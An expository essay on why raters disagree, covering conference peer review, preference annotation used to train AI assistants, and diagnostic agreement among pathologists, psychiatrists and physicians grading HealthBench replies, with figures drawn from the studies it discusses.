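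Some ICLR papers seem to divide reviewers more than noise alone would. In 2027, 215 papers received one rating of 1, one of 2 and one of 4 on the four-level scale, when independent noise of equal size for every paper would have produced about 158.

This evidence can't show how much of the disagreement comes from reviewers' lasting preferences and how much from temporary influences such as mood, because neither the NeurIPS experiments nor the ICLR data include a repeat test of the same reviewers.

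In the 2021 experiment, few split decisions came down to a decisive error. The organizers accepted any paper that either committee wanted unless someone found a fatal flaw, such as a mistake in a major result that the authors could not easily repair. Of the 203 papers with split decisions, they rejected four for this reason. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. A specialist can check whether a proof contains a mistake, but the committees had no comparable way to check how much a mistake mattered.

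## Plural answers, as measured in preference annotation

Peer reviewers have proofs and experiments to check. Companies that train AI assistants often give raters a more open task, asking which of two answers they prefer. This task should be a good place to see what happens when a question has several defensible answers.

In a typical task, a rater reads a request and two replies and picks the better reply. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Their five-point scale ran from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Developers use such choices to train a reward model, which scores any reply, and then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

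The usual formula for turning choices into scores comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If reply A scores R_A and reply B scores R_B, then

P(rater prefers A) = 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

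A lead of one point can arise in two ways. Each rater may choose A 73% of the time, or 73% of raters may always choose A while the rest always choose B. The formula does not distinguish the first case, which is noise, from the second, which is a minority taste. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) points out that the method also assumes raters are interchangeable, so that one choice per pair is enough. Data collected with one choice per pair contain no record of disagreement between raters.

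### How often people prefer the same answer

Three early figures became common reference points. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that the people who labelled its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a separate group agreed 77% of the time. For the helpfulness data that Anthropic released the same year, Wu reports 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its annotators. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, experts comparing chatbot answers agreed 80% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included.

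Recent figures cover a wider range. *TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating preference data and includes a check on 300 pairs of replies. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues asked three professionals with creative writing experience to compare stories. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Wu had 50 online annotators rejudge pairs from Anthropic's data and compared their choices with the original labels.

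| What people compared | Year | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to users' requests (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 73% and 77% |
| Replies in Anthropic's data, researchers against annotators | 2022 | 63% |
| Replies to test questions (MT-Bench), without ties | 2023 | 81% |
| The same, with ties | 2023 | 63% |
| Replies to 300 prompts, ties allowed (*TaP*) | 2025 | nearly 80% |
| Short stories (Motwani and colleagues) | 2026 | 77% to 85% |
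| Pairs from Anthropic's data, new annotators against old labels (Wu) | 2026 | 56% |
| Persuasiveness of two arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 2026 | 56% |

Stories produced some of the highest agreement in the table, even though they are a standard example of work with no right answer. The three professionals were unanimous on 70.8% of the 500 pairs, and their multi-rater kappa was 0.55. Each pair had one story from a small model and one from the same model after training meant to improve its writing. The professionals preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner.

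Raters agree more often about which of two items is better when the items differ more in quality. Readers who disagree about which of two good poems is better can still agree that both are better than the verse in a birthday card. Similarly, grant reviewers' ratings are more reliable when the proposals vary more in quality.

The low agreement on persuasiveness is just as hard to interpret. *STATe-of-Thoughts* attributes it to the inherent subjectivity of the judgment, but "more persuasive" could have a factual meaning, such as changing more people's minds. Raters would also agree at close to chance if the two arguments were about equally good. A language model's choices matched the human majority 72% of the time, which suggests that the human choices contained some shared signal. That figure is not directly comparable with the 56% agreement between individuals, because a majority is less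 noisy than one person.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, go further and argue that human ratings are not a stable standard for judging how well AI gives emotional support. They say the correlation between raters levels off at about 0.45. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two such raters would agree on the better of two conversations about 65% of the time, in the middle of the table's range.

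They add that agreement stays low even with 100 ratings per item, but adding raters makes only their average more reliable, as it does in peer review. They also raise a more serious difficulty: ratings vary with the annotator's identity and culture, in which case a repeatable average could hide lasting differences between groups. Their alternative relies partly on agreement among model graders, which can agree because they make the same errors.

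### Disagreement without a mistake

Agreement rates alone cannot establish whether a question has plural answers. A stricter idea of plural answers comes from faultless disagreement, which the philosopher Max Kölbel defined in 2004 as a case in which one person believes a claim, another believes it is false, and neither is mistaken. This is impossible for ordinary factual claims, such as "the train leaves at noon."

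Crispin Wright, another philosopher, proposed a test in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) for whether a subject deals in facts of that kind. A subject passes if we can know, before looking at any particular dispute, that at least one side must have a cognitive shortcoming, such as missing information, carelessness, bad reasoning or prejudice. Wright calls this property "cognitive command". He exempts disputes that come from vagueness, such as whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and those that arise because one person demands more evidence than another.

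Suppose two people read a pair of poems about a father's funeral. One prefers the spare, quiet poem and the other prefers the funny one. Both know the language, have read carefully and understand every allusion. Neither has necessarily missed anything, so the preference fails Wright's test. Some arguments about poems do rest on a mistake, such as taking an ironic line literally, but the test requires that all of them do.

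Suppose the two people are instead judging which of two proofs of a theorem is valid. If one accepts a step that the other rejects, either the first has overlooked a gap or the second has imagined one, so validity passes the test. But if both proofs are valid and the question is which they prefer, one person may like the shorter proof and the other the one that explains more. Like the poetry readers, they can disagree without either being mistaken. The result therefore depends on the question as well as the material. Most preference tasks ask "Which answer is better?", which can combine an issue that passes the test with one that fails it.

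The objection that poor taste is itself a cognitive shortcoming assumes what it needs to prove, unless we can identify the shortcoming without pointing to the opinion we dislike. David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men judging a barrel of wine. One says that it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other that it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key proves that both men had detected something real, but it would not have settled a dispute about whether the wine was good, and most disputes about taste have no such evidence.

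No set of ratings can settle Wright's question directly, because the test concerns what must be true of every possible dispute. But the test suggests that when a question has plural answers, people should still disagree after they have full information and have considered it carefully, and each of them should hold an actual view.

### The case for plural answers

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that AI researchers had inherited several myths about annotation, including the beliefs that each item has one true label and that disagreement is bad. When they asked online workers how medical terms in a sentence were related, they found disagreement informative because it tended to occur on sentences that expressed a relation unclearly. This is a strong argument for keeping every rater's answer instead of only the majority's, but it is weaker evidence for plural answers,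 since an unclear sentence may leave out information the reader needs.

In 2022, Barbara Plank named the idea "human label variation", a term that has since become common. She objected to "disagreement" because the word suggests that two labels can't both be right, when often more than one is plausible. Plank distinguished variation from annotation error, but in practice the two are mixed together. The second round of judgments in VariErr was meant to separate them.

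The most direct evidence about preferences comes from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which examines examples from two datasets where annotators favored different replies. The researchers built a list of causes of disagreement from 100 examples per dataset, and three of them then classified 50 new examples from each. The list includes length, formatting, personal taste, and how much background knowledge a reply assumed. Annotators also disagreed about whether a reply should help with a risky request or decline it, and about which refusal was better when both replies declined.

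These are recognizable differences in what people want, and random errors would not produce such an orderly list. However, several items could reflect missing information rather than plural answers. Whether a beginner's explanation of inflation is better than a technical one depends on who asked, and that person knows which one they need. A company's policy could settle whether its assistant should help with a risky request. The clearest case of plural answers is personal taste, as in judging a requested poem.

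Researchers inferred these causes from the replies. They could see that one reply was longer and that annotators disagreed, but not whether those who chose the longer reply would choose it again.

### Do people repeat their own preferences?

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and judged 75 of their comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one reply much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so differences in taste between people and missing facts about the user are unlikely to explain the changes.

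The test was small, with only 75 comparisons. Even if we treat them as independent, the uncertainty range for the 68% is about 57% to 78%, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as not repeating the choice, so some of the failures were not full reversals.

Still, an agreement rate of around 70% between people is poor evidence of differing tastes unless someone has also measured how often each rater repeats a choice. Suppose everyone has a lasting favorite in each pair and picks it with the same probability every time. By the formula for independent errors, 68% self-agreement means that the probability is 80%. Two people with the same favorites would then also agree on just 68% of pairs, which is higher than the 63% for Anthropic's data and not far below the 73% for InstructGPT. The comparison is loose because the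 tasks were different.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether raters always have a favorite. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Converse concluded that many had no real opinion and had answered because they were asked. Psychologists later found that people also construct preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

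Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a request was, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

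Neither percentage is a true measure of self-agreement. Most of the inconsistent PRISM pairs were near-duplicates instead of exact repeats. PluriHarms contained no exact repeats, and its 673 observations came from seven pairs of requests. In four pairs, the researchers considered one request more harmful, so people had reason to score the two differently. In the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

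The typical PRISM annotator was reportedly inconsistent on 56% of pairs, but the overall rate was only 20%. Annotators with many pairs must therefore have been far more consistent than those with few, and the 56% may largely reflect people who rated one or two pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM in which the request, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the content offered no plausible basis for a preference. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. Four were probably slips, and only one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

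These figures come only from identical items on which people had already contradicted themselves, so they do not mean that 57% of preference ratings are empty. PRISM also showed people up to four replies at a time, so a greeting might deserve a different score beside three better greetings than beside three worse ones. The classification depended on what the researchers thought a person could have an opinion about.

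Even so, the disagreement over the greeting may be neither noise nor a case of plural answers. A disagreement is faultless only if both people hold a view. Two raters who give a greeting 10 and 100, and might swap scores next week, do not represent rival standards, and there may be no correct score for them to miss either. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a real, if weak, preference, and the retest result of 68% is compatible with many such preferences.

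Consistency is an imperfect test of annotator quality. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. But on a scale that stops at 100, anyone who gives nearly everything a high score will look consistent, so removing inconsistent annotators might remove more lenient opinions along with the noise.

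A consistent rater may also be answering a different question from other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Each could repeat their own ratings perfectly, yet a clearer instruction might remove their disagreement.

Wu tested how firmly people hold to their choices with a method from psychology. After annotators had picked one of two AI replies, a new page asked for their reasons but sometimes showed the reply they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. In 91% of 200 such swaps, the annotators did not object. One annotator had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, when it was shown instead.

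This result shows how easily people justify a choice they did not make, and it casts doubt on written reasons as evidence of what drove a preference. It is less informative about the preference itself, because the page showed only one reply, so annotators had to remember an unfamiliar text, and nobody asked them to choose again. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, in many cases only afterward.

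### When more than one answer is acceptable

Raters can also disagree because the form allows only one answer. Two raters who both think a joke could fairly count as either toxic or harmless may tick different boxes. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, which they later called rating indeterminacy, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They propose asking raters for a "response set", in which they tick every answer they consider reasonable.

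Suppose people rate 100 replies as toxic or not toxic. They all agree that 30 are toxic, 30 are not, and the other 40 could reasonably be rated either way. If they have to choose one answer and pick at random on those 40, two people will agree on 80 replies on average. If they can instead give a response set, marking every answer they consider reasonable, they will agree on all 100.

Forced choices can also lead a developer to select the worse model grader. Suppose that people, when they have to choose, answer "not toxic" on the 40 borderline replies. Grader X matches people on all 60 clear cases but answers "toxic" on the borderline ones. Grader Y answers "not toxic" on the borderline replies but gets 15 of the clear cases wrong. Y matches the human choices on 85 replies and X on only 60, so a developer would select Y, even though people would consider all of X's answers reasonable and reject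 15 of Y's.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone do not generally reveal which sets of answers raters would accept, even if no rater makes an error. In their simulations, careless rating often distorted the choice of grader less than forced choices did, because errors in the human ratings affect every grader's score. One simple fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

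The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the grader chosen using forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets. The size of the gap in a given task depends on how many items are borderline and on whether people and models resolve them differently.

Response sets also offer a fairly direct way to detect plural answers. If two people choose different replies but each accepts the other's choice, neither thinks the other has made a mistake. The method can miss plural answers when two groups each consider the other's answer wrong, and a rater with no opinion may tick everything. But raters do report which replies they find acceptable, which they never do in an ordinary preference task.

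### Right answers that raters cannot check

Preference tasks also include questions that have right answers. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built pairs in which one reply was better by construction. For long factual answers, they had a model write two replies to each question and inserted false statements into one. For programming, they paired a correct solution to a competition problem with one that failed its tests. For mathematics, they paired the known answer to a word problem with a wrong answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

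They then gave model graders tools for checking replies. One tool split a reply into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each. Others ran code to test a program or a calculation. If no tool seemed relevant, the grader judged the replies as usual. The results below show how often graders based on GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, picked the better reply.

| Task and instructions | Without tools | With tools |
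|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, short instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |

In programming, every grader without tools scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The correct programs came from an existing collection, while GPT-4 wrote the faulty ones, and the graders seem to have preferred the style of a model like themselves. Running the code removed that bias.

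Tools were less useful for mathematics. On 116 problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, graders with tools picked the right answer only about 56% of the time, and the grader with detailed instructions did better without tools. Tools did help on another set of mathematics problems. So even when a problem had a definite answer and these graders could run calculations, they did not always find it.

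Three non-expert human raters also had trouble judging the long factual answers. They called 18% of the pairs ties on average, and when they chose, they picked the reply without the inserted errors 76.83% of the time. Counting ties as failures, they found the better reply only about 63% of the time. The grader with tools was right more often than the raters were when they chose.

Findeis and colleagues suggest time pressure and fatigue as reasons. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and a rater who doesn't know the subject would have to look up each one to find a single false date. The same rater can see at once how well the answer reads. Someone who can't follow a program can still see whether it has tidy comments. Findeis and colleagues also cite evidence that an assertive tone affects how many factual errors people notice. A rater who can't check an answer may therefore judge its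 style instead, and the choice will appear in the data as a preference.

In this kind of disagreement, at least one rater has missed something that a search would reveal, so the disagreement is not faultless. It can still look like a difference in taste, because one rater likes the confident answer, another likes the more careful one, and both can give reasons. Giving raters the means to check the facts helps tell the two apart. If they then converge on the accurate reply, the original disagreement was at least partly about facts. If they have checked everything and still prefer different replies, plural answers become a more likely explanation. Findeis and colleagues mostly used pairs on which experts agree, so their results cover only the first case.

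If the three raters made independent errors on the long factual answers, then at 77% accuracy any two of them would agree on about 64% of pairs, ignoring ties. The professionals who compared short stories agreed on about 80%, although their question had no answer key. Raters who all relied on the same features of style would agree on more than 64% of pairs without being more accurate.

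## Missing information in the question, as measured among clinicians

People who compare chatbot replies often can't check the facts in them. Clinicians know their subject, but the slide, interview or message in front of them may leave out something they need. Their agreement varies widely by type of question. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists matched an expert panel's diagnosis on 75.3% of breast biopsies, but on only 48% of those with atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer). When pathologists saw the same slides again, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis of atypia 53% of the time. In trials of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa between two clinicians was 0.28 for major depression and above 0.60 for several other conditions.

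### Breast biopsies

The ASCO Post reports that 115 pathologists in the biopsy research made 6,900 diagnoses of 240 cases. Each pathologist read 60 slides, one per case, and sorted them into four categories. Three specialists had already set a reference diagnosis for every case. At least nine months later, 49 of the pathologists read their slides again.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with the panel | Agreement with other pathologists | Self-agreement |
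|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Pathologists repeat their own diagnoses of atypia only ten percentage points more often than they match a colleague's. The gap would be much larger if they disagreed mainly because each had a different lasting standard. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if every pathologist were a copy of the same person.

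The overall figure of 75.3% reflects the test set more than everyday practice. The researchers deliberately made atypia 30% of the cases, although it accounts for only 4–10% of real biopsies. If 63% of the slides were benign, 7% showed atypia, 5% showed carcinoma in situ and 25% showed invasive cancer, the same pathologists would match the panel about 86% of the time.

The pathologists also had less information than they would in practice, where they can look at several slides, order extra stains or ask a colleague. For each woman, they saw one slide and knew only her age and the type of biopsy. The researchers gave them no standard definitions and didn't tell them whether to judge the cells' appearance alone or also consider how doctors would treat the patient. Because these limits were the same for everyone, the results can't show how much disagreement each one caused. The pathologists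 could partly tell which slides were likely to cause disagreement, as they matched the panel on 62% of the slides they found difficult and 81% of the rest.

Specialists can usually examine something further to check a diagnosis of invasive cancer. In one case, two of the three specialists at first missed a tiny area of invasion, which the panel confirmed when it met. More tissue from the same patient can also settle the diagnosis.

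Atypia is different because it is mainly a warning of higher risk. *Atypia detected during breast screening and subsequent development of cancer* followed 3,238 women in England with this diagnosis. Over an average of 5.9 years, 168 of them (5.2%) developed breast cancer, and 59 of the 141 invasive cancers were in the other breast. Suppose the six-year risk is 5% with atypia and 2.5% without it, and two pathologists who are equally likely to be right disagree about a slide. If the woman stays healthy, the probability that she had atypia drops from 50% to 49%. If she develops cancer, it rises to 67%. Following thousands of women can therefore show whether the diagnosis predicts cancer, but one woman's outcome rarely shows which pathologist was right about her slide.

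*Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) examines why experts disagree about such slides, focusing on a common change in which the cells lining the ducts become tall and narrow. Under UK guidelines, a woman with this change alone returns to routine screening. If she also has flat epithelial atypia, she has a further biopsy procedure and, if that finds no cancer, annual mammograms for five years. Thirteen experts judged ten slides on which a local group had failed to agree. The experts agreed on 64.1% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.22.

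All ten women had a benign result from their next procedure and a normal mammogram a year later, but knowing their outcomes to that point was not enough to answer the question.

After two online meetings, agreement rose to 77.2%. On one slide, the experts had first voted ten to three for atypia and then voted six to three against it, so at least three of them had changed their minds. Some of the other changes may be due to who was present, because only nine or eleven experts judged each slide the second time. The experts were still divided on six slides, three of them by margins of three votes or fewer, and one reason emerged in the discussions. Healthy duct cells line up in the same direction, and some experts treated the loss of this alignment as a sign of atypia while others treated it as a sign against it.

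No further fact about the patient could resolve that dispute, because the experts lacked a rule for interpreting the sign. El Sheikh and colleagues conclude that the standard definition doesn't cover the full range of mild atypia and argue for a broader one. A new definition could make experts agree more, but it would be better only if it also better identified women at risk.

### Two interviews with the same patient

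Psychiatrists face a similar difficulty without a slide to look at again. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the criteria that American psychiatrists use. Before its fifth edition appeared, researchers tried out the proposed criteria at 11 academic centers. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The trials produced usable kappas for 23 diagnoses, including these:

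| Diagnosis | Overall kappa | Kappa at individual centers |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66, 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.34 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.76, 0.18 |
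| Major depression in adults | 0.28 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder in adults (proposed) | 0.00 | 0.19, −0.04 |

If a share p of patients receives a diagnosis, a second clinician will confirm it with probability p + κ(1 − p). At the Houston center, that probability is about 52% for depression and 82% for PTSD.

Part of the disagreement in the DSM-5 trials comes from their design, in which each clinician heard a different interview. A patient who mentioned months of poor sleep to one clinician may not have mentioned it to the other. According to Psychiatric News, earlier trials often had clinicians rate the same material at the same time, which leaves out how a patient may come across differently on another day. The lower kappas in the DSM-5 trials therefore reflect both differences between clinicians and differences in what they were told.

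Clinicians might agree more often if they had more information about the patient. An accompanying editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, notes that clinicians had to reach a diagnosis after one interview, with very little information from other sources, and that this may not be enough for depression. One proposed childhood disorder, which involves constant irritability between outbursts, had a kappa of 0.49 at a center where most of the patients were in hospital, and 0.06 and 0.11 at two centers that mostly saw outpatients. The researchers suggest this may be because hospital staff can watch a child over time. But the children in hospital were also more severely ill, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra observation contributed.

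Clinicians may also disagree about depression because it often occurs alongside other conditions. The field trial report describes how one clinician might diagnose a patient with PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and an alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would agree only about PTSD. The third edition of the manual handled such overlaps with a strict ranking, in which some diagnoses overrode others. Later editions dropped much of that ranking because it discarded useful information about patients. Restoring it would probably increase agreement without adding any information about patients.

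Helena Kraemer, a specialist in study design on the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News that when two clinicians give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. That is true if one diagnoses dementia and the other finds no disorder, but it is less clear if both have noticed the same low mood and disagree only about whether to list it as a separate diagnosis.

Cognitive tests and the patient's decline over the following years can sometimes settle a dispute between clinicians about dementia, since neither depends on the clinicians' opinions. No such test exists for depression. Researchers can examine whether people with the diagnosis tend to have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatments or have affected relatives. This helps them decide whether depression is a useful category, but not which of two clinicians was right about a particular patient.

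### When a panel supplies the answer key

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test. Researchers may then ask a panel of experts to decide each patient's diagnosis and treat the panel's decision as the right answer. The "accuracy" of a test or a clinician then means agreement with the panel.

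Scoring pathologists by their agreement with a panel can rank one who shares the panel's mistakes above one who makes none. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the panel is right 90% of the time. A pathologist who is always right will score 90%. One who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the panel's, will score 82%. One who makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel will score 100%. When The ASCO Post reports that an expert panel would downgrade half of all diagnoses of atypia, the figure is a rate of disagreement with a panel of three people, not an error rate.

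Those three specialists first read all 240 biopsies separately and agreed unanimously on 180. They settled the other 60 in meetings. Of their 720 separate diagnoses, 650 matched the final ones, so at least 50 of the 60 disputes ended with the diagnosis that two of the three had already given. The researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted women's later health any better than the other pathologists' did. On 17 slides, the panel's diagnosis differed from the one that most participants chose. Using the participants' choice for those slides instead made little difference to the overall results, but this doesn't show which diagnoses were correct.

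Discussion within a panel can also make a diagnosis look more certain than it is. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes three experts who diagnosed 11 patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease from written case histories. The histories added information in stages, ending with brain scans and two years of follow-up. Even with all this information, average consensus was only 52% when the experts worked alone, but it rose to 94% after they met. Their average confidence was 85% before the meeting and no higher afterward, so they had been just as sure when their diagnoses differed. A facilitator made sure that everyone spoke, but, as with the sleep technologists who met in person, it is unclear from the figures whether the experts persuaded one another or deferred to one another.

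Researchers also have to decide what a panel may see. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the plan for comparing two kinds of scan, explains that a panel that sees the scans under test may rely on them, making them look more accurate than they are, while a panel that doesn't see them may lack the information to make the right diagnosis. A subtler version of this problem arises when a panel and a set of diagnostic criteria draw on the same theory. Bilika and colleagues, who tested criteria for a type of chronic pain against experts' classifications, concede in their *Reply to Schouten et al. Comment on Bilika et al* that this overlap may have inflated agreement.

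### Where physicians split in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, allows a closer look at missing information. It grades AI replies against lists of criteria, such as whether a reply refers an emergency to urgent care. To find out whether a model could do this grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged against one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

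Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.38. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to a dominant answer, would be about 0.66. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a newer test of how well AI summarizes clinical evidence, reports AC1 alongside kappa for this reason.

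Borgohain and Mariathas first divided up the variance in the judgments themselves, meaning the variation between "met" and "not met".

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician was judging | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else (the residual) | 81.8% |

The small figure for physicians means that few were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest, so there was little of what Kahneman calls level noise. When the researchers removed the votes of seven highly inconsistent or unusual graders, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 points. The figure for criteria arises because replies meet some criteria more often than others.

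Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise. But their model has no term for the reply, so if two physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference also ends up in the residual. The split cases allow a rough estimate of how much these differences contribute. Pairs that disagree 22% of the time imply a within-case variance of 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. After allowing for differences in strictness, disagreement accounts for about 58% of the total variance, and real differences between replies, on which physicians agreed, account for about 23%. Noise is still the largest part, but it is well below 81.8%.

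In a second analysis, researchers looked for what predicts whether physicians will disagree about a case and found that almost nothing did. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other in 300 comparisons. Physicians disagreed just as often on cases that appeared to be in their own specialty, though the researchers had to guess this from the cases each physician had received. A model that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance.

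The kind of uncertainty in a conversation did make a clear difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by kind.

| Tag | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty, which no further detail would remove | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of a split. Medical uncertainty had no detectable effect.

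### Why medical uncertainty made no difference

Physicians agree as well about unsettled medicine as they do about settled medicine because OpenAI asked them whether a reply met a criterion, not what the right treatment was.

Suppose a user asks whether a supplement will help their arthritis, and good trials have had conflicting results. Two physicians might give their own patients opposite advice, but both know that the evidence is mixed. If the criterion is whether the reply explains this, and it does, both will mark the criterion as met, because they only need to check whether the explanation is there.

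Missing information in a question can lead physicians to disagree about the reply. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen to take and mentions no medical history. The reply gives the usual dose and adds that people with kidney disease should speak to a doctor. If the criterion is whether the reply seeks the information it needs, one physician may accept the warning as enough, while another may think the reply should have included a question about medical history. They may also be picturing different patients, since the user didn't say who they are.

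So the 13.4% is not evidence that physicians agree about treatments when the science is unsettled, or that such questions have checkable answers. The same physicians, reading the same message, could agree almost perfectly on whether a reply mentions conflicting trials but split evenly on what to prescribe. Because medicine includes many kinds of question, the agreement rate for one doesn't show how much physicians agree on the others.

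A narrower question can produce better agreement. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes physicians who checked whether particular facts appeared in summaries of patients' records. A single physician's answers matched the majority answer of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.67, well above the 0.38 for HealthBench. The comparison favors the narrower task, though, because a majority is less noisy than one colleague. The 0.67 estimate is also imprecise, with a range of 0.49 to 0.83.

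### How much weight the HealthBench result can bear

The tags explain only 3.4% of the variance in whether physicians split, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most disagreement would remain if the questions were better written. Missing information may matter more than this figure suggests. If the cases with missing context had split as rarely as those with no uncertainty, there would have been about 500 fewer splits among the roughly 1,640 in the table, a drop of almost a third. The 3.4% is low because it measures how well the tags predict which individual cases will split, and 72% of the cases with missing context did not split.

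Predicting which cases would split was bound to be hard because 94.1% of them had exactly two graders, which makes a split partly a matter of luck. If every physician had an 87% chance of marking every case as met, about 23% of cases would split, and no feature of a case could predict which ones. A split between two graders also doesn't show whether a large group of physicians would divide evenly or nearly all agree.

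The reduction of almost a third assumes that missing information caused the extra splits, and nobody has tested this by supplying the information. Differences in the criteria could also explain the splits. HealthBench applies different criteria to different kinds of conversation, and the comparison of tags did not hold the criteria constant. Conversations that lack context may have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether a reply asked for enough detail.

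Physicians also sorted 3,230 cases by whether the user gave enough context. They disagreed on 35.3% of the cases without enough context and 25.8% of those with enough. This difference is in the same direction as before, which supports the role of missing information. But physicians disagreed on the cases with enough context nearly twice as often as on the cases with no uncertainty in the table above. Something besides missing context must differ between the two sets, and the criteria are an obvious candidate.

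For medical uncertainty, the data are compatible with a split rate anywhere from about 11% to 16%, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. Because the tags reflect a consensus among physicians, they may also leave out conversations in which physicians disagree about what kind of uncertainty is present.

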